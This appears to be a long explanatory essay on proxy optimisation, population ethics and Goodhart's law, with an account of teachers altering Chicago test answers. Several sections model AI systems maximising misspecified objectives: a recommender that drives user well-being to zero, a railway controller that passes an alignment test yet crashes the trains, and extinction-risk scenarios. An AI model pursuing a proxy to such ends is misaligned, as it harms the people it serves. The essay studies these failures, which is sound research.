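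People disagree about ending the need for effort partly because needing to do something is different from having the opportunity to do it. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and people still enjoy getting better at it. MacIntyre's child, who has come to care about the game itself, loses little. A nurse who valued being needed by her patients may lose more, because she can't recover that by practising on her own, and more income and spare time wouldn't replace it.

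People can welcome a small boost in mood but disagree about a large one. If a drug lifts a depressed man's mood enough for him to see his friends again, all six standards can favour it. Suppose instead that a device keeps him blissful whatever happens, so that he feels just as good when his friends stop coming. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and took this to show that people care about more than how life feels from the inside. But Carlsmith says some of his own friends hold values on which a life in such a machine would be fine.

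A survey of contented users couldn't settle this. A hedonist would treat their answers as evidence that the device works, while someone who holds an objective-list view would say the survey left out what the users had lost.

### When nobody becomes better off

The minds in the last column raise a different difficulty, because an improvement is usually an improvement for somebody. If developers create a trillion happy minds, those minds have good lives, but they weren't worse off before, and nobody would have missed out if the developers hadn't created them.

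Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose wellbeing is scored so that 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One possible future has 10 billion people who each score 80, and another has a trillion people who each score 5.

| How to compare them | Small population | Large population | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
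| Add up all wellbeing | 800 billion | 5,000 billion | Large |
| Add up wellbeing above a critical level of 10, and subtract any shortfall | 700 billion | −5,000 billion | Small |
| Take the average | 80 | 5 | Small |

Ranking populations by total wellbeing leads to what the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Counting a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some critical level avoids this, but then adding people whose lives are good for them can make the world worse. Ranking by average wellbeing has the odd result that adding a very happy person is bad if everyone else is even happier.

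Parfit also showed that the problem affects choices that don't involve creating digital minds. A large policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Suppose a government uses up the country's soil for quick growth. Two hundred years later, people have poorer lives, though still worth living, and none of them would have existed under a more careful policy. Most people still think the government made the worse choice, even though it didn't make any of these people worse off.

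Parfit proposed that, in such cases, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This lets us criticise the government without identifying anyone it harmed. It doesn't help with a choice between 10 billion people and a trillion, where the numbers differ, and Parfit said he hadn't found a theory that did.

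The view that improvement is getting what people want has particular trouble when far more becomes possible. If satisfied wants count no matter who has them, the easiest way to produce many of them may be to create minds that want something trivial. If only the wants of people already alive count, those people are free to create as many minds as they like, and how those minds fare won't matter unless someone already alive cares. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse raise a related worry about digital workers designed to enjoy their work and never complain. On some views, it would still be wrong to own them.

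### When neither option is better

Two possible lives for the same person may also be impossible to rank. Suppose Joan could have a quiet life with close friends or a life of discovery with few friends, and neither seems better. As with the choice between a poor democracy and a richer country without political freedom, the two aren't tied, because adding one more good dinner a year to the quiet life wouldn't make it better than the life of discovery. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took this as the mark of incomparability.

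The American philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many such options can be compared but are "on a par", which is different from being equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly better than some very bad sculptor. Suppose that sculptor improved by tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo. Chang doubts that one tiny step could turn two artists we can compare into two we can't. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even if neither is better and they aren't equal.

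Either account causes trouble for anyone who tries to improve things step by step. Moving from the quiet life with the extra dinner to the life of discovery isn't a change for the worse, and neither is moving from there to the quiet life without the dinner. But someone who makes both moves has lost a dinner for nothing. A society that accepts every change that isn't for the worse could get worse in the same way, and this could happen faster if the society could change faster.

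Larger changes may also leave more cases undecided. One explanation of why some changes are neither clearly better nor clearly worse is that value has several dimensions, an idea that the philosophers Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz examine in *Dimensions of Value*. Suppose a unit of knowledge is worth somewhere between half a unit and two units of pleasure, with no more exact answer. A change that loses one unit of knowledge is clearly better if it brings more than two units of pleasure, clearly worse if it brings less than half a unit, and undecided in between. If the change loses 1,000 units of knowledge, the undecided range runs from 500 to 2,000 units of pleasure.

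### How narrow a good future is

If standards diverge so much, a future that is excellent by one may be nearly worthless by another. Yudkowsky takes this furthest in *Value is Fragile*, where he argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. In one of his examples, which Carlsmith discusses, an agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. In another, an agent that didn't care about consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

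Carlsmith reconstructs the argument from the extremal version of Goodhart's law. A very powerful agent would search so far beyond familiar options that a slightly wrong goal might no longer be related to the right one. The agent's favourite option would then be no better by the right goal than one chosen at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless. But Carlsmith says this isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two goals stop being related. He also repeats the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples involve quite specific kinds of small difference. Leaving out consciousness altogether, for example, doesn't seem like a small mistake.

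If any small difference in values were enough, the argument would apply to people too. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each find the other's universe worthless. Ruth couldn't even trust herself tomorrow, since a book she reads tonight might change her values slightly. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do much better than a random arrangement of matter. But he doesn't think anyone has shown that people would come to share the same values if they reflected for long enough.

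MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a more careful version in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in *Better Futures*. They compare futures with the best feasible one, which is roughly a future better than 99.99% of possible outcomes. They give that future a value of 1 and human extinction a value of 0. Another future has a value of 0.3, for example, if getting it for certain would be as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if its value is above 0.5.

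MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably expect this to score well above 0.5, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may score far lower.

One reason is that value may depend on several things that multiply. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of five features, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and its value is the product of the five scores. Four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 average 0.74, but their product is only about 0.07. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others,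 the average value of a future is about 0.03.

This result depends heavily on the five features being independent. In the model, fewer than one future in a thousand scores above 0.5. If the features always rose and fell together, about 13% would. Real societies are somewhere in between, since people who are free are also better placed to complain about being unhappy. If the features were added instead of multiplied, one bad score would lower the overall score much less.

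The other reason is scale. If value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation throughout the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This doesn't follow if value levels off, so that one solar system of happy people already achieves more than half the maximum. But then the total depends on how bad things are counted. If good and bad level off separately, a civilisation that fills 10²² star systems and uses just one system's worth of resources for something terrible can lose about half the value of all the good in the others.

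Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes a good future much easier to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view is also implausible. On this view, if a future had millions of galaxies of misery and just enough good to balance them, it could be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system could make it mostly great.

### Abundance and exchange

Someone with more relaxed standards could say that people mainly need to be able to live the lives they want. On this view, if AI made everyone rich and left them free, most of what is worth having would follow, whatever theory of value was right. People who wanted different things could also bargain. A man who hates litter might agree to recycle if his neighbour, who cares about recycling, stops littering.

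On a larger scale, a majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave the other galaxies to a minority who wanted as many happy lives as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. In the earlier example with 1,000 units, those who value pleasure and those who value knowledge could split the 990 units left after health, and each group would get 505 points out of a possible 1,000. Both could score higher if they found a way of life that was very pleasant and full of learning.

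MacAskill and Moorhouse think some kind of trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future. But trade works badly when two groups both want as many resources as possible for purposes that can't be combined. Someone might also threaten to mistreat animals unless people who care about animals paid him not to. And chickens, future people and minds designed to be content can't bargain for themselves, so they depend on others wanting to bargain for them.

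Wealth alone may not produce enough such people. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what they would earn from a 5% return on their wealth. This is weak evidence about a much richer world, but it counts against the idea that people become generous once they have everything they need.

Those who think the target is narrow have to show that the features of a good future multiply together, or that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the good ones. They also have to persuade people to accept some strange comparisons. If the common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than that utopia for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives. Opponents of the narrow view have to show that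 value levels off early without making tiny amounts of suffering decisive, and that free exchange would protect those who can't take part in it.

Neither side has done this yet. A future can score low on MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale and still be good, and better than the present. The common-sense utopia would be an enormous improvement on today by almost anyone's standard, even if it achieved only a millionth of what is possible. Their argument is about how much people might miss, and only an argument like Yudkowsky's implies that a nearly right goal could leave people with nothing.

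### Acting without knowing which view is right

People who can't decide between the views can still act. One method is to estimate how likely each view is to be right, score every option on each view, and average each option's scores, weighted by those probabilities.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three equally likely views, where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. On one view, value grows without limit, so the common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001. On the other two, value levels off, and the utopia is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed utopia is better than a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

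This assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Suppose it matters 100 times as much on the first, because there is much more to gain on that view. The utopia and the probabilities stay the same, but the utopia's weighted average falls to about 0.016, so even a 2% chance of the best future beats it.

Real plans involve the same difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, to an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. Depending on how they put the three views on a common scale, the cautious plan comes out far better, slightly better or far worse. They find some scales more plausible than others but don't claim to have settled the matter.

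Averaging is more helpful when one option does well on every view, as curing Joan does. It can also give people a reason to avoid changes they can't undo, since they may later learn that their view was wrong. It doesn't help much if two futures are on a par, because then there is no hidden ranking to discover.

The method also requires people to express each view as a score. Many people who favour judgement would refuse, and they may be right that their view cannot be expressed that way. If someone told an AI system to maximise the weighted average of the scores, the system would be pursuing a proxy for all the views at once.

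## When pursuing a proxy makes things worse than doing nothing

Almost any proxy produces less of the underlying good than people could get by pursuing that good directly, but that alone is no reason to give the proxy up. A council that counts outings may do less for lonely people than an all-knowing council would, but still much more than one that does nothing. A more serious danger is proxy failure, where pursuing the proxy eventually reduces the underlying good. Researchers have built several mathematical models to find out when this happens.

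### What happens to everything the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of features, such as health or friendship, each present in some amount. True utility is a function that ranks states of the world by how good they are, and it increases with each feature. Nobody can write down the whole function, so a person gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The system has limited resources, and increasing any feature uses more of them. The amount of each feature also has a lower bound.

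Their example is a website that recommends things to watch and read. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best the site can do is 5 of each, a total of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

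Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a true utility of 18, and that no feature can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, with all four features at 5. But the proxy score is then 10, and the system can still raise it. It stops when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are both zero. The proxy score has more than doubled, from 6 to 14.1, while true utility has fallen from 18 to 14.1.

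Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system settles at the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy leaves out must be at its lower bound. To see why, suppose some diversity remained. Removing a little of it would free some of the budget without changing the proxy score, since diversity isn't part of the proxy. The system could then raise the score by spending that budget on revenue, so the score can't have been the highest possible. The same argument applies to any other feature the proxy leaves out.

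The proof holds however the system searches, but it assumes that every feature uses some of the budget and that the system can trade one feature for another in small steps. Ending up with none of the left-out features isn't necessarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state might even be the best one, if those features matter little compared with how much of the budget they use.

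To show when there must be harm, they add a condition called compactness. For any level of true utility, the states that fit the budget and reach at least that level must form a compact set, ignoring the lower bounds for now. A compact set includes its edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. So nobody can trade away one feature for another without limit and still reach that level. The condition is likely to hold when each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the last, or uses more of the budget.

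If the condition holds and at least one left-out feature can fall far enough, pursuing the proxy will eventually push true utility below any level, however low.

### Two worlds with the same proxy

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. In his example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is:

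2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness therefore uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before, and so does each extra unit of beauty. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. If people can't measure beauty and so maximise happiness alone, beauty falls to zero. It still uses up 1 of the 20, because 2^0 = 1. That leaves 2^x ≤ 19, so happiness ends at about 4.25, and true utility is also 4.25.

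Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on where the world started. The table compares a world that starts with 3 of each feature with one that starts with 2 of each, assuming that beauty falls only once the budget has run out.

| | Starts at (3, 3) | Starts at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Highest true utility on the way | 6.58 | 6 |
| True utility when happiness can go no higher | 4.25 | 4.25 |
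| Actual proxy loss: start minus end | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Ideal proxy loss: best possible minus end | 2.40 | 2.40 |

Both worlds improve at first, because some of the budget is unspent, and then get worse. Compactness holds in both, but only the first ends up worse than it started. The second ends slightly better, because beauty can't fall below zero. This is why Neth calls the condition too weak. It guarantees harm only if the left-out features can fall far enough.

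The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose no state can score below −100. Then every state within the budget scores at least −100, including states with less and less of everything. Without the lower bounds, this set of states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1. The new function ranks the states in the same order, so the first world still ends up worse than it began, but compactness no longer holds.

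### The balance conditions

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires every best state within the budget to have more than the minimum of at least one feature the proxy leaves out. Pursuing the proxy drives all the left-out features to their minimum, so it can't lead to a best state. This condition holds in both worlds, since the best state has 3.32 of beauty.

Minimal Balance fails if the proxy happens to include everything worth spending resources on. Suppose a unit of beauty takes the same resources to produce as a unit of happiness but is worth twice as much. The best plan is then to put all resources into beauty, and someone who maximises beauty alone will do that.

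Actual Balance holds when the present state has more than the minimum of some feature the proxy leaves out, and every possible state with only the minimum of that feature is worse than the present. Pursuing the proxy to the end must then leave people worse off, because it leads to one of those worse states. The condition holds in the world that starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6 and no state without beauty scores more than 4.25, but not in the world that starts at (2, 2).

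People can use these conditions even if they doubt that anyone can put exact numbers on the underlying good. They only need to know which states are best to apply Minimal Balance, and which states are better than others to apply Actual Balance.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that pursuing the proxy will remove every feature it leaves out, the condition means that life without one of those features would be worse than life now. But that is easier to think about than the whole of true utility. In Neth's example, a university department counts publications. The condition holds if the department's papers now have some significance and no number of trivial papers could make up for losing all of it. A council that pays its charity per visit could similarly ask whether any number of visits would make up for losing all of the visitors' kindness.

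The two proxy losses help with different decisions. Ideal proxy loss is the most utility it would be worth giving up to find out what true utility is and pursue that instead. If this took 2 units in Neth's example, people would end up with 4.64, which is better than the proxy's 4.25. If it took 3, they would end up with 3.64, and the proxy would be better. In that case, people would do best to pursue the proxy if they started at (2, 2) and to leave things alone if they started at (3, 3). Both losses assume that people pursue the proxy to the end, although stopping partway would have been better from either starting point.

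Neth thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who makes decisions by maximising something. People can't write down a utility function broad enough to include everything they value, and a function narrow enough to use is likely to fail as a proxy. His criticism includes cost-benefit analysis, so it would apply to a council that maximised WELLBYs or QALYs.

But these results concern only where the pursuit ends, not how long it takes to get there. A council with a small budget might raise its proxy a little every year for decades without reaching the point where things get worse. Neth expects AI to make proxy failure more likely, because developers train systems with a lot of optimisation pressure, and more harmful, because a single system may operate all over the world.

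### Why competence can be worse than ignorance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without the model of features and budgets, by comparing random actions with random objectives. A humanoid robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. An extremely capable robot given an objective chosen at random will do everything it can to bring about whatever scores highest, and the result may look nothing like the world people know.

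Their baseline is the best an agent could do while knowing nothing about the world or what people want. For an AI system that manages an electricity grid, this is roughly the value of the grid as people run it now. The system needs considerable skill to do much worse than that.

Unlike a random objective, a real proxy carries some information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent would need an impractical amount of this information to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean doing much worse than the baseline. The result covers fixed objectives that score outcomes, but not objectives that score an agent's actions directly, such as how closely it imitates a person. It also assumes that almost all outcomes are nearly worthless, so an agent pursuing a random objective will probably bring about one of those outcomes.

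They also prove that the same imperfect objective can produce valuable results if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. So in their model, too, an objective good enough for a weak agent can become dangerous as the agent becomes more capable.

### Measures that are occasionally very wrong

Some measures include everything that matters but are sometimes wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study these with a simple model:

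M = G + ξ

The measure M is again the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, as in the earlier model of a test score as learning plus luck, but ξ needn't follow a bell curve. For instance, a charitable foundation might score 10,000 projects and fund only those with the highest M.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the correlation between M and G changes among surviving projects as the foundation becomes more selective. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to about zero, so choosing the higher-scoring survivors no longer helps. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, so choosing them does harm.

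Which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how often very large values occur. Height has thin tails, so someone who is over two metres tall is probably only just over. Wealth has heavy tails, so a person with more than a billion pounds may well have several billion.

Suppose projects vary in value from 0 to 1, and the foundation considers only those that score at least 10. To qualify, a worthless project needs a discrepancy of 10 between its score and its value, and a project worth 1 needs a discrepancy of 9. When discrepancies have heavy tails, the average amount by which they exceed a high threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. If that proportion is two-thirds, the worthless projects that qualify score 16.7 on average, and those worth 1 score 16. The foundation would do better to choose at random among the qualifying projects than to pick the ones with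 the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies. If ρ is the correlation between M and G over all the options, selecting a smaller share than ε = √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that is about the top 14%. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a bell curve, people can be far more selective and better scores will still mean better options. The limit is then very roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)).

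| Correlation over all options | Limit with a heavy-tailed discrepancy | Limit when both follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About the top half | About the top 12% |
| 0.99 | The top 14% | The top one in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | The top 1% | No practical limit |

Two measures could both have a correlation as high as 0.99 with the goal, and only one be safe to maximise. This is because correlation describes all the options together, most of which are ordinary, and gives little information about the few with extreme scores.

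The rule of thumb can also be too cautious, because it comes from cases where the goal has a fixed maximum. If some projects are thousands of times better than others, the goal has a heavy tail too, and a very high score may be a sign of a very good project. When the goal's tail is the heavier one, M becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring projects. When the discrepancy's tail is much heavier, selecting for M still does harm eventually, but only at more extreme scores. In one of their calculations, the harm began only at about the top one in four million, though the rule of thumb would have set the limit at the top one in 256.

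In this model, selecting projects by the proxy does no worse on average than choosing them at random, as long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal. A better project then always has a better chance of passing any threshold than a worse one. A very strict threshold can still lose the gains that a moderate one would have produced.

### When the worst options have the largest errors

That protection disappears if bad options tend to have the largest errors, which may often be the case. For example, a school that teaches badly has more reason to alter its marks than one that teaches well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has the same variance and an average of zero at every value of the goal, but has heavier tails when the goal is lower. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the measure rises.

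Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this kind of dependence more generally. They find that the dependence makes little difference when the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. The correlation between the proxy and the goal still shrinks towards zero among the top scorers, but the goal itself keeps rising, so they call this case benign.

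Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy a variance of 0.25. If the two are unrelated, raising a high threshold on the measure by one point raises the goal by about 0.8 points. If better options tend to be underestimated, with a covariance of −0.3, the same change raises the goal by about 1.08 points, so the goal rises faster than the measure.

Their other case combines a thin-tailed goal, which can't fall below zero, with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. Raising the threshold then drives the expected goal towards zero, which is worse than choosing at random. Surprisingly, the expected goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is somewhat thinner. Doubling a high threshold cuts it to about a quarter in one setting, but can cut it to a sixteenth with a thinner tail. The result therefore depends on which options have large errors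 as well as how often those errors occur.

People rarely know in advance that pursuing a proxy will make things worse than doing nothing, especially if the measure was tested before anyone acted on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen. They choose between versions of the system using a measure that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure's correlation with the goal was 0.8. The version that was best for the user scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version with the highest measure scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this toy example is compelling evidence about real systems.

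*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction between weak and strong forms to general-purpose AI. It adds that a training objective is at best a proxy for what people want, and that the trained system doesn't fully satisfy even that objective.

### A dangerous proxy can pass a strict test

If a correlation over ordinary cases isn't enough, developers could insist on a stricter test. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) suppose researchers could guarantee that an AI system's values match people's values in all but a small share of possible states. They ask whether a proxy could pass this test and still be catastrophic, meaning that pursuing it hard enough always leads to the state people value least.

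In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on. If one turns, there is a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

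The system assigns the same values as people do to three of the four states, so it passes any test that allows disagreement about a quarter of them. But it assigns the highest value to the crash, so it will crash the trains if it is good at reaching high-value states. With 20 switches there would be more than a million possible settings, and such a system could still pass a test that allowed one mistake in a million.

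More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, only complete agreement rules out every catastrophic proxy. The test can be looser if they regard many states as perfect, because values can't exceed 1, so a bad state can't score higher than a perfect one. If 100 of 1,000 states were perfect, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about at least 101 of the 1,000.

The problem is worse when states vary continuously, as positions and temperatures do. For any true utility and any required accuracy short of perfection, Cross and colleagues can construct a catastrophic proxy that meets that requirement. Roughly, they copy the true utility almost everywhere and add a very thin spike of high scores at the worst state. Random checks would almost never land on the spike, but a powerful optimiser would eventually find it.

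A proxy that includes everything people care about can still have this problem if it weighs those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose AI system optimizes for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The system might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many cheap meals as possible.

How much harm a proxy can do depends on the worst state in which no feature can increase without another decreasing. In Neth's example, one such state has 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The world would end up there if the proxy left out beauty, or if it counted a unit of happiness as 20 units of beauty. A modest error in the weights does little harm in this example. If the proxy counted happiness twice as much as beauty, the world would end up with 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a total of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible.

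Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic proxies can pass a strict test, but say they have not shown that training is likely to produce one. They call their thin-spike proxy unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass such a test to match people's values well.

The probability depends on how mistakes arise, which their model doesn't include. Suppose the railway system gets exactly one of the four states wrong, chosen at random, and gives that state a random value between 0 and 1. It will crash the trains only if the mistake concerns the crash and the value is above 0.9, which has a 2.5% chance.

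In a world with a million states and 1,000 random mistakes of this kind, at least one wrongly valued state would almost certainly score above 0.9. If no state had a true value above 0.9, the system would probably choose one it had wrongly valued. But real mistakes are unlikely to be scattered at random. A system that has learned that crashes are bad at 999 junctions will probably treat them as bad at the next one too. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple proxies, but the result would depend on how one measures simplicity.

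### Whether real trade-offs are so harsh

Critics of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model object that it assumes the trade-offs that make the proxy harmful. In the model, increasing any feature uses up more of the budget, so the system always gains by cutting back on whatever the proxy leaves out. In practice, many good things go together. Children who sleep and eat well usually learn better, so a school that cared only about test scores might still have a reason to feed its pupils. It's even harder to raise three or four good things while lowering a fifth that usually goes with them.

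A small change to Neth's example removes the net loss. Suppose beauty can't fall below half the amount of happiness, perhaps because people can't be very happy in ugly surroundings. Someone who maximises happiness alone then ends with 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, a total of 6 instead of 4.25. The world that started at (3, 3) loses nothing by the end, and the world that started at (2, 2) gains 2.

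*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, argues that a proxy's correlation with a goal doesn't show that the proxy is safe to maximise, but that not every proxy becomes harmful when maximised. Whether one does depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

Pursuing a proxy could sometimes turn out better than expected. *The reverse Goodhart problem* points out that whenever pursuing a proxy U serves a goal V worse than expected, one can define another goal, 2U − V, that it serves better than expected. Suppose U and V both start at 2, and pursuing U raises it to 6 while V falls to 1. Then 2U − V rises from 2 to 11.

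That goal is artificial, but the essay has a more natural example. Someone who wants the highest average welfare could use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. If they optimize the proxy hard enough, average welfare might rise faster than the proxy does.

Commenters on the essay reply that these cases, unlike most proxies, include a reason for the link between proxy and goal to hold in unfamiliar conditions. The goal 2U − V contains the proxy, which explains why they rise together. Average welfare can't be lower than the welfare of the worst-off person, so if the proxy rises without limit, the average must too. GDP has no such link with human flourishing. The two have been correlated in the conditions people have seen, but that alone is no reason to expect them to be correlated in very different conditions.

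Pursuing a proxy may cause losses along the way even when the proxy is mathematically linked to the goal. For example, average welfare can never fall below the welfare of the worst-off person, but it would probably fall if a government spent its whole health budget on tiny gains for that person.

It seems fair to expect anyone who wants to pursue a proxy very hard to explain why it will keep tracking the goal, and a high correlation in past data isn't an explanation. Those who predict harm should also have to identify something the proxy leaves out that would actually get worse.

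The formal models are weaker evidence about the most extreme claims. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lists conditions a model must meet to help us judge whether pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. For example, the model can't treat concepts such as happiness or harm as basic ingredients, because much of the worry is that nobody can specify them exactly. It must also let the agent dismantle almost any part of its surroundings. A model with one number for happiness and another for beauty doesn't meet these conditions. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the extinction claim is true, but they suspect that a model meeting all their conditions might be too complicated to analyse.

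### A race between better proxies and smaller margins

One way to reconcile the two sides is to ask how much ability an agent needs to separate things that usually go together. A weak agent may be unable to make people much happier without also making their surroundings more beautiful, while a stronger one might be able to. So at any given level of ability, a proxy is close enough to true utility if its error falls within some margin, and this margin shrinks as ability grows.

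In Neth's example, the margin shrinks as the system becomes more capable. As long as beauty can't fall below half of happiness, a proxy can leave beauty out and still produce a total of 6. Suppose a more capable system learns to make people happy in ugly surroundings, so that beauty can fall to zero. To reach 6, the proxy must now give beauty at least a quarter as much weight as happiness. A proxy that was good enough before would now produce a total of 4.25.

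But greater ability may also improve the proxy. If AI systems learn what people want from examples, conversations and corrections, a more capable system might learn it more accurately. It might learn that people care about beauty, even though nobody put it on the list. So the proxy's error and the margin for error may both shrink as systems become more powerful. People stay safe if the error shrinks faster than the margin, but if it shrinks more slowly, the systems eventually destroy much of what people value.

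This is more hopeful than the theorems alone would imply, since they hold the proxy fixed while the system pursues it to the end, but it doesn't guarantee success. A system still can't learn what people want from their behaviour without some assumptions about how people choose, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. It could also understand people's values very well and still pursue an older proxy that its developers never replaced. And developers may not notice that the margin has shrunk until after the system has used its new abilities.

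Nobody can predict the outcome from the theorems alone. It depends on how easily some things people value can improve while others get worse in practice, and on how quickly people notice when this happens. Schools, hospitals and companies were pursuing proxies long before AI systems were, and their records give some idea of both.

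## What happened when organisations pursued their measures

To find out whether pursuing a measure did good or harm, researchers need evidence which the people under pressure to perform couldn't easily alter. In Chicago's schools they used a second test, and in the English health service they used patient surveys, death records and a comparison with Scotland.

### Altered answers in Chicago

Every May, children in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test of reading and maths. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The city then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that didn't improve could lose its whole staff. Children in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up.

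In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated, for instance by changing pupils' answers. They searched every test answer from third to seventh grade between 1993 and 2000 for two signs. One was a big jump in a class's scores followed by a very small gain or a fall the next year, because cheating raises scores without raising what pupils know. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as fifteen weak pupils all getting the last five questions right.

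In most classes, suspicious answers and unusual jumps in scores were largely unrelated. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, far more than expected also had an unusual jump in scores. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cutoff they used.

The true figure was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt tested their method by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the cheating less than 60% of the time. But when they simulated a teacher who had taught half the class enough to get six more questions right, it wrongly flagged cheating in only 2% of cases.

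In spring 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the main test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows how much scores had risen since the previous spring, first on the main test and then on the retest.

| Classes | Reading, main test | Reading, retest | Maths, main test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |
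| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The classes in the last row kept nearly all their gains, so their teachers seem to have been very good. The third row is the most worrying. On the main test these children seemed to have made slightly more progress than average, but they had really made about half as much. Anyone who used the main test to find children who needed help would have missed them.

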